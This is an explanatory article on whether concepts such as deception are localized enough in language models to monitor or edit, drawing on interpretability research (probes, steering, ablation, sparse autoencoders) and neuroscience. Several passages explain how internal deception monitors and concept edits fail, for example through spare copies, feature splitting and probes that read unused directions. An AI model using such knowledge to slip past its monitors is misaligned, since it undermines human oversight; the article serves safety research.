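# Are safety-relevant concepts localized enough to monitor or edit in one place?

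## What it means for a concept to be in one place

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps come from training on examples, so no programmer decides where the network stores what it learns. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, have to find out afterwards. They often ask whether a concept has an identifiable place in the network. A concept here is a property of a text or situation that people can name, such as "this statement is false" or "this is a test". Neuroscientists have argued over the same question about the brain for decades.

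Some methods for making language models safer assume that a concept is in one place inside the model. A monitor checks that place for a concept such as deception, and an edit changes or deletes it so that the model can no longer act on the concept. Either works only if the concept is there and nowhere else that matters. A monitor misses deception that bypasses the place it checks. Deleting a dangerous fact achieves little if a second copy survives elsewhere, and the edit damages arithmetic if the model also uses that place for arithmetic. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), people increasingly rely on such monitors, using simple classifiers of a model's internal numbers to watch for toxicity, untruth or deception. A classifier's score shows whether the model encodes a concept, but not how.

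### Neurons, layers and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, often thousands long. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer has two main components, the attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and the MLP then works on each token separately. The MLP contains the neurons, which take a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and pass the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights in those sums, and they stay fixed while the model runs, but the model computes new activations for every text.

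Neither component overwrites what it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running total:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (MLP output)

This total is the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it, a late layer can still use what an early layer added. The layer where a concept is easiest to read may therefore not be the layer that computed it.

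An activation of three numbers marks a point in a room, with one number per axis. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the same geometry applies. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, also one per axis. The dot product measures how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, one that runs exactly along one axis.

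### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The vocabulary for how neurons represent concepts comes largely from brain research. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, calls a code localist, or local, when the activity of a single neuron has a meaning by itself. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over several neurons represents each concept, and each neuron helps represent several concepts, so one neuron's activity can't be interpreted without the others. A distributed code is sparse if each concept uses only a small fraction of the neurons.

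The codes differ in how many concepts they can represent. If 100 neurons can only be on or off and each concept has its own neuron, there is room for 100 concepts. If each concept is a pattern of exactly five active neurons, there is room for 75,287,520, the number of ways to choose five neurons from 100. If any pattern is allowed, there is room for 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

The five-neuron code can represent more concepts than the local code, but it can't always distinguish concepts that are present together. The local code can, even when all 100 of its concepts are present. In the five-neuron code, two concepts present at once may activate ten neurons, and those ten contain 252 different five-neuron patterns, so the active neurons alone don't show which two concepts are present. Silencing a neuron in the local code deletes one concept and leaves the other 99 intact. In the five-neuron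 code, each neuron belongs to 3,764,376 patterns, so silencing it removes a fifth of the active neurons from each of those patterns but deletes none of them. Roy, who argues that the brain uses a local code, lists this resilience among the advantages of distributed codes, but it is an obstacle to deleting a concept.

### Superposition

Because artificial neurons take graded values, a network can also store more concepts than it has neurons, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. A space with n axes has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, the concepts that overlap with it seem slightly present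 too. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so interference causes them few problems.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks small enough to inspect completely can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 to the score of each neighbour, which causes errors unless the network filters it out. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that large language models store features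 this way.

If they do, a concept can have its own direction without having its own neuron. When there are more directions than neurons, directions have to span several neurons, and a neuron will respond to several unrelated concepts.

A neuron's response to several concepts does not mean that the concepts overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two concepts at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the concepts do not overlap, so an edit along one direction leaves the other unchanged. Whether editing one concept affects another depends on the angle between them, which inspecting neurons one at a time does not reveal.

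A concept may also need more than a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the superposition hypothesis to allow for features that need several dimensions together. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, which requires two dimensions. This reading is contested because, according to Shi and colleagues, several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into one layer can produce a similar circle.

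### Four kinds of place

"In one place" can mean at least four things. The narrowest is a single neuron. Looking for a concept in one neuron makes sense only where the neuron axes are special, as they are inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function there acts on each number separately. The residual stream has no such axes, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

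In the residual stream, the natural candidate for a concept's location is a direction at a particular layer, and often at a particular token position. Finding one direction that works does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing may capture only part of how the model represents refusal across its layers.

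A layer, or a component such as an MLP or attention head, is a coarser place. Researchers search at this level by copying a component's activations from one input into the model's run on another, then checking whether the output shifts toward what the first input would produce. A positive result narrows the search but doesn't show what else the component does.

The fourth kind of place is a set of weights, and unlike the others, it is permanent. If a model can recall a fact on demand, the fact must be in its weights in some form, even when it does not appear in any activation. Changing activations as the model runs does not change the weights. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that methods claimed to achieve "unlearning" this way offer no protection against a person who has the weights, because that person can run the model without the change.

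### How to read, add and remove a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations h, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b separates the two groups. A simpler recipe, the difference of means, needs no fitting. It subtracts one average from the other:

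v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs, replacing h by h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Ablation removes something to see what the model can no longer do. To ablate a direction, researchers first scale it to length one, call the result r, and subtract from the activation whatever lies along it:

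h′ = h − (h·r)r

An example with three numbers shows how this works and how it goes wrong. Let h = (3, 1, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score along r is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times r from h gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2), which scores zero along r, so the concept is gone by the measure that guided the edit.

Suppose a second concept lies along (0, 1, 0). Its score falls from 1 to −1.08 because its direction overlaps with r by 0.8, and 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.08. An overlap of 0.1 would have lowered the score by only 0.26, so the angles between directions matter a lot in practice. Suppose also that the network keeps a spare copy of the first concept along (0, 0, 1) that did not show up in the texts used to find r. That copy still has a score of 2, and any later layer that uses it will behave as it did before the edit. Steering has the same side effect on the second concept. Adding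 2r to the original h gives (4.2, 2.6, 2), which raises the target score from 2.6 to 4.6 and the second concept's score from 1 to 2.6.

### Five tests

Five questions can be asked of any proposed location.

1. **Reading:** can a probe detect the concept there, on examples outside its training set?
2. **Removal:** does deleting the concept there stop the behaviour?
3. **Addition:** does adding it there produce the behaviour?
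4. **Side effects:** do the model's other abilities survive the change?
5. **Durability:** does the result hold in new situations and after further training?

Barez and colleagues set out similar criteria, called necessity, sufficiency, specificity and stability, with a formula for each. Necessity, for example, is one minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before it. Their sufficiency test is harsher than the addition test because it disables everything outside the chosen place and measures how much of the behaviour remains. They also ask for controls. Deleting almost anything will lower a model's performance somewhat, so removing the chosen components has to lower it more than removing random components of the same size. A flexible enough probe can find a pattern in noise, so its accuracy has to beat that of a probe trained on randomly assigned labels.

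Being able to read a concept from one place is weak evidence that it can be removed there, because a model can carry information that it never uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many learned directions, and ranked the directions in two ways: by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing directions that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

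The probe-only directions still moved the probe's score the most, so an engineer who judged the edits by that score would have chosen the one with the weaker effect on the model's answers. The stronger edit did not make the model truthful. Across 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of the facts. This result covers one model and one two-answer task, but it directly shows that the edit that most changes a probe's score may not be the one that most changes the model's answers.

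Part of that gap comes from how people fit probes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes read their target accurately along directions the network did not use, because random variation in a sample gives even an unused direction a slight correlation with the target. Penalizing large probe weights, with the penalty tuned on the results of interventions, mostly fixed the problem.

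A failed test can also mislead. If removing information leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may not have been using that information, or it may have switched to another copy. A probe can also fail to detect a concept that is present. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which a single number stores two concepts, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both occur together. If the concepts are independent and each appears in 5% of texts, that happens in one text in 400. Yet the best linear probe can never account for more than half the variation in either concept, however rare they are.

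Even when a concept can be read from a single neuron, ablating that neuron can have a smaller effect in one model than in another. Shi and colleagues review a search by Gurnee and colleagues for single neurons that detect a property. Ablating one that responded to French text raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

The ranking changes again when the task is to add a concept. The same survey covers a benchmark by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts, in which difference-of-means directions were among the best detectors. For steering, they scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Successful steering is also weaker evidence about location than it seems because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a strong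 intervention can produce the behaviour through pathways the model does not ordinarily use.

Whether a location stays reliable has to be tested separately for reading a concept and for intervening on it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls a signal weakly decodable if a probe finds it in data like the probe's training data. The signal is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after a deliberate change to the inputs on which the concept depends. Neither test shows whether the model uses the signal to make decisions. Directions can also drift during further training while behaviour stays the same, so a location found in one saved version of a model may be out of date in the next.

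### What a monitor needs and what an edit needs

A monitor has to pass the tests of reading and durability. The tests of removal, addition and side effects do not apply, because a monitor changes nothing in the model. Its errors are missed cases and false alarms. Barez and colleagues defend probes for this purpose because a safety filter has to flag danger but need not explain it. A monitor can even read a by-product of the concept, as long as the by-product is present whenever the concept is. This condition is hard to meet, since a probe that actually tracks a topic or a turn of phrase will seem to work very well until the topic changes.

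Evidence for an edit has to come from intervening on the model, by removing the concept if the aim is to stop a behaviour or adding it if the aim is to cause one. The edit also has to leave other abilities intact and last, in some cases even when people retrain the model to undo it. A high probe score is at most a hint about where to edit. If the model has several copies of a concept, a monitor only has to cover one that is reliably active, but an edit has to reach every copy the model can use.

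## Concepts and memories in the brain

Neuroscientists were looking for concepts in single cells decades before anyone looked for them in language models. The best-known name for such a cell, the grandmother cell, began as a joke. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces it to a 1969 MIT lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. In Lettvin's story, a Russian surgeon treats Portnoy, the hero of a Philip Roth novel, for his troubled relationship with his mother by finding and removing the brain cells that encode her. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but loses all associations with his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

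A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one complex thing, such as a particular person, and to nothing else. Lettvin used the term to mock the idea that the brain gives complex concepts their own cells, but experiments had given that idea serious support. They had shown that neurons respond selectively and that neurons that respond to similar things often lie close together. They had also shown that responses grow more specialised at each stage of vision, from edges to shapes to objects, so a cell for one person seemed like the next step. The term stayed vague, and Barwich notes that writers often failed to distinguish a cell for one's own grandmother from a cell for grandmothers in general.

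### Neurons that respond to one person

Researchers can seldom record single neurons in people, and they do so mostly in patients with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons implant electrodes in these patients' brains to find where the seizures start, and the patients stay in hospital for days or weeks until enough seizures have occurred. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes detect when individual neurons fire. Many of the electrodes go into the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and plays a large part in memory.

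*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported neurons in the medial temporal lobe that responded to very different pictures of the same person. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. A patient first looks at about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, each shown six times for one second. If a neuron responds to one of them, the researchers later show the patient other pictures of the same person or object. The most famous neuron responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Some neurons also responded to a person's written name, and a later study found responses to the name spoken by a computer.

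A photograph looks nothing like a written name, so these neurons, which researchers call concept cells, respond to something closer to meaning than to appearance. Their firing reveals which person a patient is looking at but usually not which picture. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) found that the firing distinguished between pictures of the same person in only a minority of cases, though it more often distinguished pictures from names. Concept cells also fire when a patient imagines or recalls the person, and they do not fire when a picture appears too briefly for the patient to recognise it.

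### How many concepts one neuron serves

On average, these neurons respond to 1–3% of the pictures. A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 looks like a grandmother cell, but an adult can recognise far more than 100 things. In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the neurons' sparseness, a, which is the fraction of all the things a person knows that make a given neuron respond. Suppose that a neuron responds to s out of S pictures. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of a afterwards:

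p(a | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S−s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the most likely value of a is 1%. At that rate, if the patient knows 10,000 things, the neuron should respond to about 100 of them, nearly all of which were not in the test.

Waydo and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to 1,425 neurons from 34 sessions with 11 patients, including the many neurons that responded to nothing. They estimated that *a*, the fraction of neurons that respond to a given picture, most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%, with a mean of 0.54% under their stricter definition of a response. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about 5 million.

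These figures also explain why so many neurons seem to respond to only one thing. An average session used 88 pictures. A neuron with a sparseness of 0.54% has a 38% chance of responding to at least one of them, and if it does, a 78% chance of responding to exactly one. Most responsive neurons would therefore look like grandmother cells in a half-hour session, even if each responded to a hundred other things outside the session.

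A true grandmother code would have produced far fewer responses. If each neuron responded to one thing in 10,000, an average session with 42 neurons and 88 pictures would contain 0.37 responsive neurons, whereas the actual average was 7.9. Patients saw familiar people and places, which raises the count, but familiarity would have to raise it about twentyfold to explain the difference.

The estimate is still rough. It assumes that all neurons are equally sparse, which predicts 15.9 responsive neurons in an average session, twice the actual number. Some of the silent neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and excluding half of the silent neurons raises the mean to 0.9%. Electrodes also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which biases the estimate upward. Waydo and colleagues also considered that the neurons might represent only recent or familiar things. Each neuron might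 then respond to just one or a few of several hundred such items, though a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons.

Neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things, so the 5 million neurons for one person are scattered among the rest, and Lettvin's surgeon could not remove them by cutting out one small area. At a sparseness of 0.54%, the main obstacle to deleting a concept is finding all of its neurons, because removing them would do little other damage. If concepts were uncorrelated, any other concept would lose only about 0.54% of its neurons. Associated concepts would lose more, since some neurons respond to related pairs such as Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

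### All-or-none or graded responses

Waydo and colleagues counted each neuron as either responding or not. Neuroscientists disagree about whether concept cells really work that way.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) argue in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that the hippocampus represents each concept with a sparse group of neurons that carry almost no detail. In their account, the group acts as a pointer to distributed patterns in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which hold the sights, sounds and facts. Groups in the hippocampus can overlap, which links things a person has encountered together. For example, one neuron responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A neuron for the category of *Rocky* characters would have responded to all three. In other experiments, a neuron that responded to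 one picture began to respond to another within hours of the patient learning to pair them.

*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, released in October 2025, tested the all-or-none view directly. The researchers analysed each neuron's firing in real time and chose new items by how close they were in meaning to items that had already produced a response. The neurons' responses were graded, following tuning curves that were steepest in the hippocampus. Models that place meanings in a continuous space also described the activity of the whole population better than models that sort meanings into categories.

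The standard method could easily have missed this grading. A fixed set of 100 mostly unrelated pictures leaves wide gaps in meaning between them, and a neuron whose response fades within one of those gaps will look all-or-none. Earlier recordings contained hints of grading. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a paper that argues for grandmother cells, quotes a report of a neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey and, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

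Graded tuning is evidence against a strict on/off code but not against a sparse one, because a tuning curve can be narrow enough to cover only a few things. But with graded tuning, the number of concepts per neuron depends on where researchers set the threshold for a response. When Waydo and colleagues lowered theirs from five standard deviations above baseline to three, the mean sparseness rose from 0.54% to 1.2%. The *Rocky* neuron is hard to explain by similarity of meaning alone, since Stallone seems no further in meaning from Mr. T than Lundgren does. However, it is a single neuron that Arruda and Quian Quiroga picked as an illustration, whereas the tuning study varied meaning systematically.

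### Meanings that take many neurons to read

In some recordings from the same region, concepts look much more distributed. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to narrative speech. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, so one neuron's firing did not identify a meaning. Across all the neurons, however, activity patterns differed more for words that differed more in meaning, as measured by BERT, a language model that takes the surrounding words into account. The relation reversed with Word2Vec, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. It also reversed among words with very similar meanings, perhaps because more distinct patterns make those words harder to confuse.

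Context also affects single neurons in the cortex. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan et al., 2024) reports that 19 of 133 neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded selectively to broad groups of words, such as foods, animals or actions. The researchers scored selectivity from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every group, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. They also tested nine of the selective neurons with the same words in random order instead of in sentences, and the average score of those nine fell from 0.34 to 0.19.

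*Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity* (Gerken, Darcher and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of single neurons with populations. The researchers recorded 2,286 neurons in 29 patients as they watched *500 Days of Summer*. A network trained on the neurons' combined firing to detect whether the character Summer was on screen scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most single neurons scored close to 0. Leaving out the neurons that responded individually to Summer's appearance made little difference, and using only those neurons lowered the score. A simpler decoder did best with the 500 most informative neurons, about a fifth of the total, and few of these responded to her individually. For camera cuts, by contrast, the individually responsive neurons carried most of the useful information.

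Two features of the study weaken this evidence against concept cells. Gerken and colleagues chose the film because its actors were relatively unfamiliar to German audiences, but concept cells respond mostly to people the patient already knows. The study also pooled neurons from 29 brains, so it measures the information those neurons contain together, which may differ from what any one brain uses.

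The study also shows how a decoder can appear to work far better than it does. When Gerken and colleagues split the film's frames at random into training and test sets, the score for Summer was 0.99, because almost every test frame had a near-identical neighbour in the training set. When they left 32-second gaps between the sets, the score fell to 0.31. A probe on a language model can also score misleadingly high if its test texts closely resemble its training texts.

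### Content and context

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, tested whether neurons respond to a picture the same way when the context changes. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". The patient then saw two pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that best answered the question. For each session, the researchers selected four pictures that some neurons had responded to in earlier tests.

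The firing of 597 neurons depended on the picture, and the firing of 200 depended on the question. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired for every picture as long as the question had been "Older?". Only 73 neurons belonged to both groups, and only 50 responded to specific combinations, such as a train after a question about brightness.

This separation makes both kinds of information easy to read in new situations. A decoder trained to identify the pictures under some questions was 99.5% accurate under others, compared with 25% for guessing. A decoder trained to identify the questions was 76% accurate on pictures outside its training set, compared with 20% for guessing. In the terms used for language models, content and context lie along nearly perpendicular directions. But the separation is incomplete. In the hippocampus, 21% of the neurons that responded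 to pictures also responded to the question, compared with 7% of the other neurons.

The brain still has to connect the picture with the question. Bausch and colleagues found that picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus, tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus. This pattern was absent before the task and persisted after it, as it would if the task had strengthened connections between the two groups. But only six sessions had picture neurons and question neurons in these respective regions, and the effect was significant in three of them.

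### Killing or silencing the neurons behind a memory

These recordings don't show whether the brain depends on the recorded neurons. The clearest experiments that interfere with neurons are in mice. *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (Jin-Hee Han and colleagues, 2009) reports one of the best known. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013), a review from Han's laboratory, explains how the experiment worked.

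The mice learned to fear a tone that came with an electric shock, and froze when they later heard it. This learning takes place in the lateral amygdala. About 70% of the neurons there are thought to receive the relevant signals, but only about a quarter change their connections during learning. Han and colleagues could not know in advance which neurons would change, so they used a protein called CREB to influence the selection. Neurons with more CREB fire more readily. Earlier work had shown that in normal mice, neurons with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to become part of the memory.

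The team injected a virus that infected a small share of the neurons in the lateral amygdala and raised CREB levels in those neurons. The mice carried a blocked gene for a diphtheria toxin receptor, and the virus also made the infected neurons produce an enzyme that unblocked it. Three days later the mice learned to fear the tone. After a first test confirmed the memory, the team injected the toxin, which killed only the infected neurons. When the mice heard the tone again two days later, they froze much less, and they still did 5 and 12 days after the toxin injection.

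Several controls rule out simpler explanations. In other mice, the team killed a similar share of neurons that had no extra CREB, and the memory survived. Mice that lost their high-CREB neurons before training learned normally, so the damage had not disabled the amygdala. A fear memory formed before the virus injection also survived, and mice that had lost their fear of the tone could learn it again. Killing the high-CREB neurons therefore removed a specific memory, and the loss lasted as long as the researchers tested it.

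The experiment had a large advantage over most edits because the researchers had helped choose which neurons would store the memory. Josselyn writes in *Continuing the search for the engram* that the extra CREB "drove" the memory into those neurons. The experiment therefore shows that a memory can depend on a small, removable set of neurons, but it does not provide a way to find that set when a memory forms without such intervention.

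Silencing neurons has a different result from killing them. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) describes an experiment in which Yu Zhou and colleagues gave high-CREB neurons in mice a receptor from fruit flies. A peptide that binds to the receptor made those neurons less active, and the mice recalled the tone poorly. Without the peptide, they recalled it normally. Mice with silenced neurons and mice with dead ones would behave much alike on the day of the test, so only later tests can distinguish an inaccessible memory from an erased one. Language models that recover after an ablation raise the same problem. Han's mice showed no recovery over twelve days, which makes erasure likely but does not prove it.

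### One memory in many regions

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, looked for the engram of one fear memory across the whole mouse brain. Their mice learned to fear a chamber where they had received shocks. The researchers labelled the neurons that became active and counted them in 247 regions. In 117 of these, more neurons were active than in mice that had stayed in their home cage, both during learning and during recall. In a separate experiment, the same neurons were active on both occasions more often than chance would predict in 88 regions. The two lists agreed on about 60% of regions.

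Roy and colleagues tested 12 regions to see which can produce the memory. In each region, they made the neurons that had been active during learning sensitive to light, then switched those neurons on while the mice were in a harmless chamber. This made the mice freeze in nine regions, including the hippocampus, amygdala and parts of the thalamus. It had no effect in the other three, which included areas for vision and touch. Activating randomly labelled neurons in those nine regions did not cause freezing. In a further experiment, activating several regions together produced stronger recall than activating fewer.

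A memory spread over much of the brain can produce both Han's and Roy's results if acting on it depends on a small group of neurons. Han's experiment, which removed neurons, seems to place a memory in a few of them, while Roy's, which switched neurons on, seems to spread it over much of the brain. Suppose one region stores the sound of the tone, another stores the pain of the shock, and the mouse freezes only if signals reach a small group of neurons in the amygdala. Because the regions are connected, switching on either one can make the mouse freeze. Killing the small group stops the freezing but leaves both regions intact.

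Roy and colleagues found that many of the regions had functional connections to the engram neurons in the hippocampus or amygdala, as this explanation requires. The two experiments do not test the explanation directly, since Han's mice feared a tone and Roy's feared a place. If the explanation is right, an edit at a bottleneck can stop a behaviour completely while leaving most of the knowledge behind it intact. Anything that provides another route to that knowledge could then bring the behaviour back.

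### Losing events and losing meanings

In people, the causal evidence comes from injury and disease. Surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing part of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, before anyone knew how important the region was for memory. Arruda and Quian Quiroga review the effects. H.M. could no longer form new memories and lost some recent ones. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not recall where it was or who came. But he did about as well as healthy people on tests of general knowledge and meaning. He did have subtle problems with meaning, which researchers later attributed to damage further forward, in the anterior temporal lobe.

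Semantic dementia has nearly the opposite effect. People with this degenerative disease, which destroys tissue in the anterior temporal lobe, lose their knowledge of concepts, while their grammar, fluency and memory for events remain relatively intact. Magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt this area in healthy people also impair tasks that involve meaning, but not other tasks. A common explanation is that the area works as a hub that combines what an apple looks like, how it feels to hold and what people do with it into a single concept, while the details stay in other parts of the cortex. Damage to the hub weakens conceptual knowledge broadly rather than removing "apple" alone.

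The patient H.M. lost much of the region where researchers find concept cells, but he kept his concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga's account can explain this. They propose that concept cells help people remember events, while the cortex stores what things mean. Monitoring concept cells could therefore detect a concept very well, but deleting them would leave the person's knowledge of it largely intact.

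### From brains to artificial networks

The brain uses both sparse and distributed codes, so a system that handles concepts need not use only one of them. Which kind a language model uses is a separate question. Arruda and Quian Quiroga connect the sparse code of the hippocampus to the rapid linking of unrelated things after little experience. A language model acquires its knowledge through long training and then runs with fixed weights, so it may not need a code suited to rapid linking.

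Similarities between brains and models are also weaker evidence than they seem. Franch and colleagues took the idea of a vector-like code from language models and then used language models to measure meaning, so part of the resemblance may come from the measuring tool. Researchers can, however, record language models much more completely than brains. In the data that Waydo and colleagues analysed, an average session recorded 42 of about a billion neurons and used 88 pictures, while the patient knew thousands of things. With an open model, researchers can record every neuron on as many texts as their computing resources allow.

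## Neurons and learned features inside language models

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features that seem unrelated. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that fires for both tigers and cars. A monitor on that unit could not show which of the two had activated it.

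The toy models of superposition explain why training would produce such neurons. In the earlier example, two concepts that each appear in 5% of texts share a single number. Sharing loses both concepts when they appear together, which happens in one text in 400, while storing only one concept would lose the other in one text in 20. Sharing produces a tenth as much squared error.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, since concepts that do not overlap can also produce them. Zhang and colleagues add that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary, because the texts that activate a neuron may share a pattern that people have no word for.

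In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) give stronger evidence of superposition in a real model. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations of the sentences that had it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding the directions for a sentence's three attribute values to the overall average approximated a component's activation well.

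To edit an attribute, the researchers subtracted the direction for its current value and added the direction for the new one. More than 80% of the time, the model then gave the same answer as when they copied in activations from a sentence that really had the new value. To their knowledge, nobody had separated superposed features in a realistic language-model task before. But the method needs a label for every attribute, so it can't find concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

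### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, to find such directions without labels. They run the language model on a large collection of texts, record the activations h at one place in the network, and train a second network to rewrite each h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

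The first line computes a list f with one number per feature. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features are off for any given text. The second line multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its number in f and adds up the results to reconstruct h. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

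The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total activity. Each direction is held at length one because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny values of f with long directions. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values of f.

The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one set of SAEs uses 16,384 features to describe activations of 2,304 numbers. Neither term of the loss measures whether a feature matches a concept. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one anyway, because if an activation is the sum of a few concept directions, describing it with those directions should give a low loss. But a different description may give an even lower loss. Researchers label features by looking at the texts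 that activate them.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on their sentences about names. The position attribute has only two values, so two features would have been enough, but the SAEs consistently split it into ten or more. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences with the same position value. The groups hardly overlapped, and nothing meaningful seemed to distinguish them. SAEs trained from other random starting points or on other data found similar features more often than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting. Splitting can also lower the loss, even with unlimited data. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many suitably random features can achieve a lower loss than an ideal SAE with two.

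If a concept's cases are split evenly among ten features, an alarm on one feature misses 90% of them. This fault is easy to overlook because the alarm is correct whenever it goes off. Some concepts split into features that are easier to interpret. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "Mathematics" feature that splits into algebra, geometry and other subjects. An engineer who knows all the features a concept has split into can set an alarm to go off when any of them fires.

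In absorption, a general feature doesn't fire where a more specific one does. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because the feature for that word already encodes the initial S. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose that the activation for "short" contains "starts with S" at strength 3 and, at right angles to it, the rest of the word's meaning at strength 4. Two separate features incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. One feature along the combined direction reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that when reconstructions are equally good, a penalty applied to one text at a time favours splitting and absorption. TopK has the same bias because it limits the number of active features, and absorption uses one where separate features would use two.

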